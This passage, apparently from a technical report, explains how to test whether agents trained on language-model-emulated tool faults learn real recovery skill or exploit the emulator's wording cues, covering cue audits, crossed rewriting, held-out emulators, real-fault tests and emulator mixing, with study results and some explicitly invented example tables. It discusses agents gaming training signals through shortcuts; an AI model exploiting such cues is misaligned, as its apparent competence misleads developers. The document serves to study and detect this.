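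Using code to choose faults at random doesn't stop the emulator from producing unplanned ones. In stress tests of its tool emulator, *SynthTools* found that 94% of replies were correct, and that 58.3% of the mistakes were errors returned for valid calls. The emulator made no mistakes on 57% of tools, but on about 10% it made two or more in eight to ten calls. Many mistakes occurred where a tool's description didn't specify what should happen, so the emulator had to make it up. An agent trained on such tools could learn to avoid those with vague descriptions, even though the real versions might work well.

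## Tests that tell a shortcut from a skill

When the same emulator writes both the training faults and the test, an agent that has learned the emulator's habits can score as well as one that has learned to recover. Four tests can help tell these agents apart, and the stronger ones generally take more work. A cue audit examines only the training data. Crossed rewriting checks whether the agent reacts to a particular cue, while a held-out emulator can expose cues that nobody thought to check. Testing on real faults shows whether the agent recovers in the setting where it will be used.

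### Cue audits of the training data

A cue audit measures how well a simple classifier can predict the fault kind from features that shouldn't reveal it. The developer collects the emulator's fault messages and the fault kind the trainer requested for each. The developer then masks the content, such as status codes, field names and waiting times, trains a classifier on the remaining words, and tests it on messages from other tasks. A second classifier uses only the step number at which each fault occurred. Neither should do better than always guessing the most common kind. In the earlier example with the word "temporarily", a classifier trained only on the wording would be right 95% of the time instead of 50%.

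The method comes from research on language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should have made the task impossible. It was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for guessing the most common label. Words like "nobody" indicated a contradiction, and sentence length was also informative. Some cues probably came from the instructions, whose sample answer included the words "animals" and "outdoors". Sample errors in an emulator's prompt could introduce similar cues.

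Language models leave even stronger cues than people do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions given to crowd workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' text, compared with 72% on the human text. To contradict a premise, GPT-4 often wrote that the people in it were "swimming in a pool", a phrase it used more than 10,000 times. An emulator that writes thousands of outage messages could also repeat stock phrases.

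A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the agent uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) shows the difference with examples edited so that a hypothesis-only model is bound to get them wrong. Models trained on both sentences got most of them right, so they were using the premise despite the cues in the hypothesis.

Some of the predictive wording may only repeat the content. A more exact audit compares a classifier given only the content with one given both the content and the wording, and the improvement measures what the wording adds. This comparison would still miss over-tidy messages, because their content alone identifies the fault. To catch those, the developer can check whether the content predicts the fault kind equally well in logs from real tools.

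A low score can mislead too, because a cue may be visible only when combined with something else. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together always revealed the label but neither did alone. They also found a natural case in SNLI, where their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the cases it had got wrong.

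An emulator could hide a cue in the same way. Suppose it writes "temporarily" in every passing fault at the first call, every lasting fault at later calls, and no others. If the combinations of fault kind and position are equally common, the word or the position alone predicts the fault kind 50% of the time, but the two together predict it perfectly. An audit of pairs of features would find this cue, but no audit can cover every combination.

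Deleting the examples that give the answer away can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" from the data would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

The audit's classifier can also help test a trained model. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A developer could similarly compare how well an agent recovers from faults whose wording suggests the right kind of fault and from those whose wording suggests the wrong kind. But the hard faults may be harder for other reasons, so it is better to create matched pairs.

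### Crossed rewriting

Crossed rewriting varies a cue and the fault independently. Suppose the training emulator's messages included an apology for nearly every outage but hardly ever for a reservation code that matched nothing. The travel agent should retry after an outage and ask the customer about a bad code. To find out whether it responds to the fault or to the apology, a tester writes four messages, one with an apology and one without for each fault.

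| What is wrong | With an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | `503 Service unavailable. Sorry about that!` | `503 Service unavailable.` |
| No such reservation | `404 No reservation matches QX7K2M. Sorry about that!` | `404 No reservation matches QX7K2M.` |

The agent then attempts the same bookings with each message, and the tester records how often its next action is to repeat the call. These retry rates are invented.

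| What is wrong | With an apology | Without an apology | Effect of the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 92% | 48% | 44 points |
| No such reservation | 56% | 12% | 44 points |
| Effect of the fault | 36 points | 36 points | |

This agent can partly tell the faults apart, because with the same wording it retries 36 points more often after an outage than after a bad code. But the apology has a larger effect, raising the retry rate by 44 points. In training, the agent mostly saw outages with an apology and bad codes without one. Its retry rates in those two cases are 92% and 12%. The 80-point difference combines both effects, but it makes the agent look excellent at diagnosis. An agent that ignored the apology would have the same retry rate in both columns.

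If the tester changes only the apology and the agent behaves differently, the apology must be the cause. This makes the test much stronger than an audit, as long as the rewriting doesn't change the content. An apology is easy to test because it carries no information about the fault. The word "temporarily" is harder to test because adding it to a message about a service that has closed for good makes the message false, and an agent that retries may be reasonably acting on what the message says. The tester can avoid this by adding or removing the word only in messages about temporary outages, where both versions are true.

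If a test finds no shortcut, that result applies only to the cues the tester varied. Paraphrasing the messages with a language model changes many words at once, but some of the emulator's style would probably remain, as style did in Sun and colleagues' paraphrased replies.

Rewriting can also make a task harder for any agent, trained or not. The closest large experiment, in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes a control for this, though it concerns the names of tools rather than faults. It studied agents that had learned by imitating a stronger model's recorded runs. Its test, PIPE, renames the actions an agent can take, so that "click" might become "press", but keeps the tasks and the effects of the actions the same. One version uses synonyms and the other uses meaningless symbols. Both keep a full description of what each action does.

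PIPE was applied to 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym benchmarks. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three AgentGym environments, before and after training on recorded runs.

| Environment | Qwen3-8B | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before training | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | After training | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
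| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Before training | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | After training | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Before training | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | After training | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In SciWorld, training added 26 points with the original names but only 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols, so more than half of the gain depended on the names. In ALFWorld, the trained agent scored 5 points higher than the untrained one with the original names but more than 10 points lower with new names. In WebShop, training produced a very large gain, and nearly all of it remained with new names. The same kind of training can therefore produce mostly skill in one environment and mostly a shortcut in another.

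AgentLM-70B, a model fine-tuned on AgentBench runs, scored 50.2 on AgentBench's version of WebShop, but only 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. GPT-5-mini, the untrained control, barely changed with synonyms (36.2 to 34.2) but fell to 1.3 with symbols. AgentLM's drop with synonyms therefore points to a shortcut, but its drop with symbols may only mean that the symbols made the task too hard.

The trained agents' mistakes look like a failure to recover from errors. In one WebShop run where "press" had replaced "click", the agent kept trying to click, even though the environment had listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions.

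Gu and colleagues also developed a measure that difficulty should not affect. They offered the agent both the old name and a synonym for each action, and calculated how often it used the old name relative to the synonym. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, this ratio was 15.5 for the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM, and 0.96 and 1.23 for two models without the training. But the two measures don't always agree. In WebShop, AgentLM-70B had a ratio of 0.93, meaning no preference for the old names, yet its score collapsed when they were removed.

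They also tested a Qwen3-8B model repeatedly during training. In a database environment, its score with the original names rose at first while its scores with new names fell, and the gap narrowed only later. A developer who picked the version with the best score on the original names could have chosen one that relied heavily on them.

None of these agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and none of the changes involved a fault message. PIPE shows that crossed rewriting can expose a shortcut that ordinary scores do not reveal, but it does not estimate how often fault training creates one.

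### A held-out emulator

A held-out emulator changes all of the writer's habits at once, including those the tester hasn't noticed. The developer trains one agent with each of several emulators and tests every agent with every emulator. If S_ij is the success rate of the agent that trained with emulator i and meets emulator j in the test, the measure of shortcut learning is

gap = mean of S_ii − mean of S_ij (i ≠ j)

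The gap is the average advantage of meeting a familiar emulator. Here is an invented example with two emulators.

| Agent's training emulator | Tested with A | Tested with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% |

The agent that trained with A drops 20 points when B writes the faults. But B's faults are harder on average, with the two agents succeeding 55% of the time on them and 65% on A's. The gap adjusts for this by averaging over both agents. Success averages 65% with familiar emulators and 55% with unfamiliar ones, so the gap is 10 points, half of the drop in the first row.

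LOGIGEN's cross-model test with simulated customers had only one training model, so it could not make this correction, though tracking scores through training partly made up for it. For a fair comparison of fault emulators, code should choose the type and timing of each fault and give every emulator the same instructions. Otherwise the gap could reflect differences in the faults rather than in how the emulators write about them.

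Small gaps take many episodes to detect. Suppose the true success rates are 70% with the familiar emulator and 60% with the new one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of episodes needed with each emulator is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.70, p₂ = 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

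n = (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.01 ≈ 356

The tester therefore needs about 356 episodes per arm, or 712 in all. In the two-by-two matrix, the familiar and unfamiliar conditions each cover two cells, so about 178 episodes per cell would be enough to detect an average gap of this size. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed, so telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,377 per arm.

These figures apply only if the episodes are independent. Four attempts at the same booking give less information than attempts at four different bookings, because an agent that fails at a booking once will probably fail at it again. The calculation also leaves out random variation between training runs. With one agent per emulator, even thousands of test episodes measure only those particular agents, and a second training run with the same emulator might produce an agent that performs differently.

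A clear gap indicates that the agent depends on some habit specific to its emulator, but not which habit. It could be a stock phrase or a tendency to supply the remedy. Crossed rewriting can then narrow it down.

A small gap is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because emulators can share cues. Proebsting and Poliak built such a matrix for their classifiers, with human text as one source. On each source's text, the best classifier was the one trained on that source, but classifiers trained on one language model's text did much better on other models' text than on human text. If two emulators' outage messages both contain apologies, an agent that relies on apologies will pass a test with either emulator. Adding more test emulators helps (*MIMESIS* used nine held-out user simulators), as does adding a column of error messages recorded from real tools.

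### How independent NoisyAgent's test was

The fault training in *Learning to Act under Noise* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a test emulator was really new. Chen and colleagues' method, NoisyAgent, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to disturb both the tools' replies and the simulated customer's requests. At most half of the attempts at each task contained this noise. Training began without any noise, and the noise became more frequent and severe once it lowered the agent's success rate by less than 5 points.

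The agents were tested on two parts of AgentNoiseBench, which add noise to the benchmarks τ²-Bench and VitaBench. The results are simple averages of the agents' scores in six domains, such as retail, airlines and food delivery.

| Agent | Test with noise (%) | Test without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Trained without noise | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Trained with noise | 25.9 | 29.9 |
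| Qwen3-32B before training | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Trained without noise | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Trained with noise | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Training with noise raised scores by 3.8 and 4.7 points in the noisy tests and by 1.3 and 1.8 points in the others, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning by the same algorithm. The agents didn't seem to gain by retrying everything, since the smaller agent made fewer tool calls per task in the noisy retail tests after noise training (11.4) than after ordinary training (13.7).

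It is unclear how much the test noise differed from the training noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that writes its noise only as a "strong language model", so it could be the same Qwen model or a relative. Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also worked on NoisyAgent, and the noise categories are nearly the same. For tool replies, the main difference is that the benchmark lists incorrect facts separately, while NoisyAgent counts them as misleading.

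The benchmark's prompt does provide some independence. Wang and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the noise writer's instructions to get the score of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as low as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. That process had no connection to the training noise, so it may well have produced different wording.

The training and test tasks may also overlap. The main text of *Learning to Act under Noise* describes synthetic training environments, but an appendix lists training tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks the test is based on. An overlap couldn't explain the advantage over ordinary training, which used the same tasks, but it would make the test a weaker check on whether the agents can handle new situations.

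In the matrix, NoisyAgent has one training emulator and one test emulator, and nobody outside the project can tell whether they are the same. Chen and colleagues could clarify this by naming the model and repeating the test with the training emulator and with a model from another developer. They would also need to score tool faults separately, since the published scores include the effects of customers' confusing behavior.

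### Real faults from real tools

Only real faults from real tools can test whether the agent will recover in deployment. A developer can set up a working copy of the booking system and stop its database, revoke the agent's access or cut the network connection. Kaynar and colleagues similarly blocked agents from files and let the operating system produce the error. In such a test, no language model writes the error messages, and an outage lasts for a period of time rather than a number of calls.

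An agent that does well on emulated faults and badly on real ones may have learned a shortcut, or the real faults may be harder. Running both sets on an agent that had no fault training would help separate these explanations, as the untrained models did in PIPE. Success can also be misleading if an immediate retry always works, as in AgentRobustBench, so the test needs faults that call for different responses, with a separate score for each.

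A fault test can also fail to create the situation it is supposed to measure, as He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *SSCBench*. They asked whether agents rely on false information from a tool even when they have evidence against it. Code produced the faults, and the shops and airlines were simulated, but the same problem could affect a test on real tools.

In one of the four faults used by He and colleagues, the agent asks to change a flight, and the tool reports success without changing anything. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. He and colleagues confirmed for every case that an agent could find the evidence before it needed to rely on the false report. But the agent decides whether to look, so it may not see the evidence. The results below are from the 141 runs of this fault in their main analysis, which covered five models.

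| When the agent saw that the reservation was unchanged | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The agents relied on the false report in 101 runs, or 72%. In 84 of those runs, they had no contrary evidence when they first used the report. When they did have it in time, they relied on the report in 17 of 57 runs, or 30%, so the 72% rate overstates how often they ignore contrary evidence. The other 84 failures show that agents often don't check, which is a different weakness and needs a different remedy.

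The overall rate is even less informative for individual models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, but it never saw the evidence, so those failures don't show how it handles contradictions. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled only once.

Small changes to the interface also affected whether agents checked. In a separate comparison with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue that had prompted agents to look up the reservation. Agents then looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. If an emulator's success messages always came with such a cue, an agent could learn to verify changes only when prompted.

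A test of fault recovery can fail to measure the intended skill in the same way. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the travel agent can recognise a lasting outage from repeated failures. If the agent switches to another tool after one error, it never sees a second failure, so its success doesn't show how it would have interpreted one. The tester should therefore record which faults the agent encountered and what it had seen before each decision, and count only the runs relevant to the question.

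Runs need to be sorted carefully by whether the agent relied on the fault, because language models aren't yet reliable at this. He and colleagues gave a judging model the record of each run, along with a description of the fault and the evidence against it. The judge gave verdicts on 20 runs in which the agent had met the fault without relying on it, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them. When agents had relied on the false information, the judge identified the exact step where this began only 49% of the time.

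## Does training with several emulator models remove the shortcut?

If an agent has come to depend on one emulator's habits, the obvious remedy is to train it with several. Zeng and colleagues suggest this for simulated customers but did not test it. For fault emulators, the argument has four steps:

1. Emulators have different habits, so a cue that predicts the fault kind with one may not predict it with another.
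2. When many emulators write the faults, a cue that works with only one of them earns little reward.
3. The agent can't tell which emulator wrote a message, or gains nothing by knowing.
4. The rule that still earns reward is to work out what is wrong and respond to that.

Each step can fail. Emulators may share habits, an agent may learn to recognise the emulators, and rules that require no skill at recovering from faults may still earn reward.

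### "Temporarily" with two and three emulators

In the earlier example, emulator A writes "temporarily" in 95% of passing faults and 5% of lasting ones. Relying on the word leads to the right choice 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the sound rule (wait, retry once, then switch). Suppose the trainer adds emulator B, which uses the word the opposite way. For example, B might write that a permanently closed service "cannot be restored, even temporarily". If A and B each write half of the faults, the word appears equally often in both kinds, and relying on it leads to the right choice only 50% of the time.

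An agent that recognises which emulator is writing can still be right 95% of the time by treating the word as a sign of a passing fault when A writes it and a lasting fault when B does. So the trainer adds emulator C, which puts the word in half of its messages at random.

| Emulators in training | Follow the word | Follow the word as each emulator uses it | Wait, retry once, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
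| A | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| A and B | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| A, B and C | 50% | 80% | 90% |

With three emulators, the agent that recognises them scores 95%, 95% and 50%, an average of 80%, which is lower than the sound rule's score. After B was added, the sound rule beat only an agent that ignores which emulator is writing. After C was added, it also beat the agent that recognises the emulators, because C's use of the word is uninformative. The result therefore depends on how each emulator uses the cue as well as on how many there are.

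The sound rule wins in the table, but an agent can do better by mixing strategies. If it follows the word with A and B and uses the sound rule with C, it is right 93.3% of the time. If emulators like A and B write a share s of the faults, this mixed strategy is right on 90 + 5s percent of them. With two such emulators out of 20, its advantage over the sound rule is half a percentage point. That may be too small for a noisy training process to pick up, but some advantage remains as long as emulators like A and B write any of the faults.

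Recognition also has to be very good to pay. If an agent that always follows the word identifies A or B correctly with probability r, it is right with probability

0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.90r

An agent would be right on more than 90% of faults only if it identified the emulator more than 94.4% of the time. If it identified the emulator 80% of the time, it would be right on 77% of faults.

Sun and colleagues' classifier passed that mark for every pair of chat models, but it read whole replies, and a short fault message gives less evidence of which model wrote it. But the evidence adds up over an episode. If each message favours the true writer by two to one, four messages give 94.1% certainty, just below the mark, and five give 97%. An agent that gets all its replies in an episode from one emulator may recognise that emulator by the time a fault arrives. A trainer can make this harder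 by choosing a new emulator for each fault.

Whether agents would learn such a rule is unknown. It combines the word and the writer, which are useless separately, much like the paired code words in Feng and colleagues' dataset. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, so an agent might learn the sound rule early and then have only five points left to gain from a more complex one.

Emulator B is also a convenient assumption. Most language models probably use "temporarily" in its ordinary sense, so they would all use it more often for passing faults than for lasting ones. As before, following the word beats the sound rule as long as a − b, the difference between the word's frequency in passing and in lasting faults, is above 0.80. In an equal mix of emulators, the average of a − b must be above 0.80. Three emulators with differences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70 average 0.83, so the word is right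 91.7% of the time and remains the better rule. Adding ten more emulators like them would not change that. Adding just one that used the word at random to the original three would lower the average to 0.63 and the word's accuracy to 81%, making the sound rule better.

### Habits that different models share

The similarity between emulators is therefore critical, and language models from different companies often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They compared the answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone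 case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Part of this similarity comes simply from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of them already scored above 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real. The critics' own data include a striking case of it. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. (Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics.)

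Human answers provide a baseline for these numbers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Several human volunteers had also answered these prompts.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

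Switching models produced more variety than asking the same model again, and closed a little over half of the gap in variety with a group of people. But 245 of the 253 pairs of models were still more alike than two people. The other eight pairs all involved very small models whose output in languages other than English was often incoherent. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the reason one model's answers resemble each other, but they report no such check for pairs of models, so the 0.750 figure is less certain.

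Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has described a link between the models. The same study found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A trainer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

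Evidence from simulated users is closer to agent training. In *MIMESIS*, one fixed agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three frontier models as the customer. All three made the tasks easier by about 20 points, so a mix of them would have the same bias. With two small Qwen models as the customer, the agent's success rate was 15 and 16 points lower than with real people. An even mix of frontier and Qwen models would bring the average close to the real rate, but neither kind would behave like a real customer.

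None of these studies examined error messages, and similar answers need not contain the same cue to the fault kind. Most relevant, Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's giveaway phrases also worked fairly well on other models' text. A trainer can run the same check on fault emulators before training any agent. If a classifier trained to predict the fault kind from emulator A's wording also works on emulator B's messages, the two share the cue, and mixing them will not remove it.

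The reasons for the overlap are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data, or that text written by one model may end up in another's training set. The second mechanism does work when it is deliberate. Sun and colleagues found two models much harder to tell apart after both were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Developers who fine-tune several emulators on the same tool logs could make them more alike in the same way. This would be harmful if another emulator had written the logs, but not if they came from real tools.

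The trainer can also give every emulator the same cue. If every emulator's prompt asks it to explain each failure, they will all write over-tidy messages, and following the advice in those messages will work with all of them. If the same program decides when calls fail, the timing is the same whichever emulator writes the message. An agent that has learned that a third try always works would do just as well if the trainer added more emulators. Mixed training still rewards any rule that exploits a regularity the emulators share, and recovery skill is only one such rule.

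### Several physics engines for one robot

The idea of training across simulators comes from robotics, where a robot that learns in simulation can depend on the simulator's errors. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues popularised a remedy called domain randomization. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures while randomly varying the colours, lighting and camera position. With enough variety in training, a real picture should look like one more variation. Other researchers likewise varied physical quantities such as friction and mass.

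Changing the friction doesn't change the rest of the physics engine, including how it calculates contact between a foot and the floor. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained controllers for a humanoid robot in several engines at once. The robot had to imitate 14 movements of varying difficulty. The training engines were IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and the main test used a fourth, MuJoCo, in which no controller had been trained. An attempt failed if the average error in the position of the robot's body ever exceeded half a metre.

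| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 52.8 points is over IsaacSim, the worst single engine. The gain over IsaacGym, the best, is 6.4 points, on only 14 movements. The choice of engines mattered, as it did with the emulators. The pair without IsaacGym did no better than Genesis alone, which suggests that much of the three-engine success came from including IsaacGym.

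Mixing did better in other tests, where controllers trained in two engines outperformed those trained in either one alone. When Lei and colleagues held out IsaacGym, controllers trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 14.3% and 4.3% for controllers trained in just one of those engines. When they held out IsaacSim, training in the other two engines together gave a success rate of 82.9%, against 72.1% for the better of the two alone.

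The comparison with ordinary domain randomization covers only one movement. Controllers trained in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim with varied parameters succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo. Training in both engines without varied parameters also gave 10%, although the robot followed the movement more closely. Training in all three engines gave 100%. The improvement is large, but a test on one movement can't establish that training in several engines generally works better than training in one with varied parameters.

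The order of training mattered too. Controllers trained in one engine after another improved little in unseen engines, or did worse, which Lei and colleagues attribute to forgetting. This suggests mixing the emulators throughout fault training instead of giving each its own phase.

They also ran controllers from mixed training on a real Unitree G1 robot, and all of them worked without further training. But those controllers had also trained with varied parameters, and the paper describes no single-engine controller on the same robot, so the test does not show how much of the success was due to mixing.

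### How far the comparison with robots holds

*PolySim* proves that a mix of engines with the best weights has a gap to reality no larger than that of the best single engine. The proof assumes that reality lies closer to some mix of the engines than to any one of them. An arbitrary mix has no such guarantee, as the pair that scored 10.0% in MuJoCo illustrates.

The same reasoning applies to emulators. If emulator i writes a share w_i of the faults, the agent in effect trains with

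p_mix(o | h, a, k) = Σ w_i p_i(o | h, a, k)

The frequency of any word in the mix is a weighted average of its frequencies in the individual emulators. The difference a − b is likewise a weighted average of the emulators' differences, so no choice of weights can move it outside their range. If every emulator uses "temporarily" 70 to 90 points more often in passing faults, and real tools use it equally often in both kinds, every mix differs from real tools by at least 70 points.

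The comparison with robots holds in some ways. Raising one emulator's temperature or rewording its prompt is like varying the friction in one physics engine, because the output stays close to what that model or engine usually produces. A second model, like a second engine, can differ in ways that no setting of the first would produce.

Physics engines, though, approximate the same laws by different methods, so there is some reason to hope that their errors will differ. Language models are trained on overlapping text, and sometimes on one another's output, so their errors are more likely to coincide.

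A language emulator is also easier to recognise than a physics engine. *PolySim* converts every engine's output to the same units and layout, so the controller can recognise an engine only from how the robot moves, whereas an agent can recognise an emulator from its wording. Working out which physics applies is also useful to a robot in the real world, where it can estimate the friction of a floor in the same way. But an agent can't use what it has learned about emulator B using "temporarily" in reverse when it works with a real server.

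A controller trained on both slippery and rough floors may have to compromise between the different movements they require. Training with several emulators avoids this problem because a temporary outage calls for the same response however an emulator words it. An agent can therefore ignore style without doing worse in deployment.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, a research agenda by Liu and colleagues, recommends domain randomization for language-model agents, with varied timeout rates and unpredictable retry patterns, but reports no experiments of its own. Zhou and colleagues tried randomization in ToolRL-DR, and the agent seems to have become more persistent but no better at diagnosis. An agent trained with variety learns to ignore whatever varies, but it learns to tell faults apart only if the reward depends on it.

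### What experiments with language models have found

No published study appears to have trained agents with a mix of fault emulators and measured how well the agents recover. The closest experiments either compare tool emulators one at a time or mix simulated users.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares two tool emulators for training a 35-billion-parameter agent on 4,000 simulated environments. The environments are modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, scheduling, files and similar work. One run used Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the emulator, and the other used the larger of the two purpose-built Qwen-AgentWorld models.

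| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent learned almost nothing from one emulator and a good deal from the other. An even mix might combine their strengths, or it might replace half of the useful episodes with poor ones. The comparison doesn't show which would happen, and it doesn't measure recovery from faults.

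Older work on dialogue systems supports mixing more directly. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, used several user simulators to train a system that helps users complete tasks. It performed better with unseen simulators than a system trained with only one. However, the simulators played customers, and no tools failed.

Mixing user simulators can also make them more realistic as a group, if they complement one another. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real people in conversations about coding and writing. They sorted the conversations by how the user behaved, then measured how far each simulator's mix of behaviours was from that of real users. In 30% of the comparisons between simulators, the pair behaved nearly alike.

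On the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had distances of 0.246 and 0.248 from real users. Choosing between them at random for each conversation lowered the distance to 0.226. Two groups of real users were 0.028 apart, so mixing removed only about a tenth of the excess over that baseline. Combining Gemma 4 31B (0.297) with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.427), which is similar but less realistic, gave 0.346, worse than Gemma alone. Mehri and colleagues did not train any assistants on these mixtures, so it is unclear what an assistant would learn from even the better one.

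What an assistant learns from a single simulator can also carry over, if the simulator is realistic enough. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant, changing only the simulated user. Some simulators were a Qwen model prompted to play a user, in one case with a variety of personas. Another was the same model fine-tuned on text written by real users. The scores below, out of 100, come from judging models.

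| Simulated user in training | Tested with the basic role-player | Tested with an unseen simulator fitted to real users |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The three assistants differ by barely a point with the basic role-player, so the first two columns of training and testing would have made them look about equally good. With the unseen simulator, training with personas closed a little under 40% of the gap between training with the basic role-player and training with the fine-tuned simulator. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the basic role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

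These assistants had no tools, and Suh and colleagues did not test a mixture of models. Their results still give trainers a reason to compare a mix of emulators with one good emulator before committing to the mix. The unseen simulator was similar to the winning one, since both were models fine-tuned on real conversations, but the study with people supports the same conclusion.

An experiment would need to separate the effect of the number of fault emulators from the effect of their variety. One agent could train with a single emulator, a second with three closely related emulators, and a third with three that use the audited cues in different ways. All would train for the same number of episodes, with code choosing the same faults at the same moments, and would then be tested with an unseen emulator and with real tools. If variety helps but number alone does not, only the third agent should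 recover from faults clearly better than the first. A fourth agent, trained only with the best of the emulators, would show whether any gain came from variety or from including a better emulator.

### What a mix costs

Running several emulators takes more computing power, since each has to stay loaded or be accessed through a paid service. The slowest can also delay the rest. In *PolySim*, a round of training took 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone and 4.9 seconds with IsaacGym and Genesis, because Genesis alone takes 4.7. Coordinating the engines added little time. With language emulators, a trainer could reduce the waiting by giving the slow model fewer faults to write, but the faults would then be less varied.

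An agent can also learn a weak emulator's mistakes. In dialogue systems, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021), in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, warn that errors made by a diverse set of user models can quickly spread into the agent's behaviour, so they limit how much the agent interacts with those models. For emulated tools, Liu and colleagues note in *EnvSimBench* that inconsistent replies and unnoticed errors in the simulated state corrupt the reward. If one emulator confirms a rebooking and then shows the old flight at the next lookup, an agent that did everything right may be marked as having failed.

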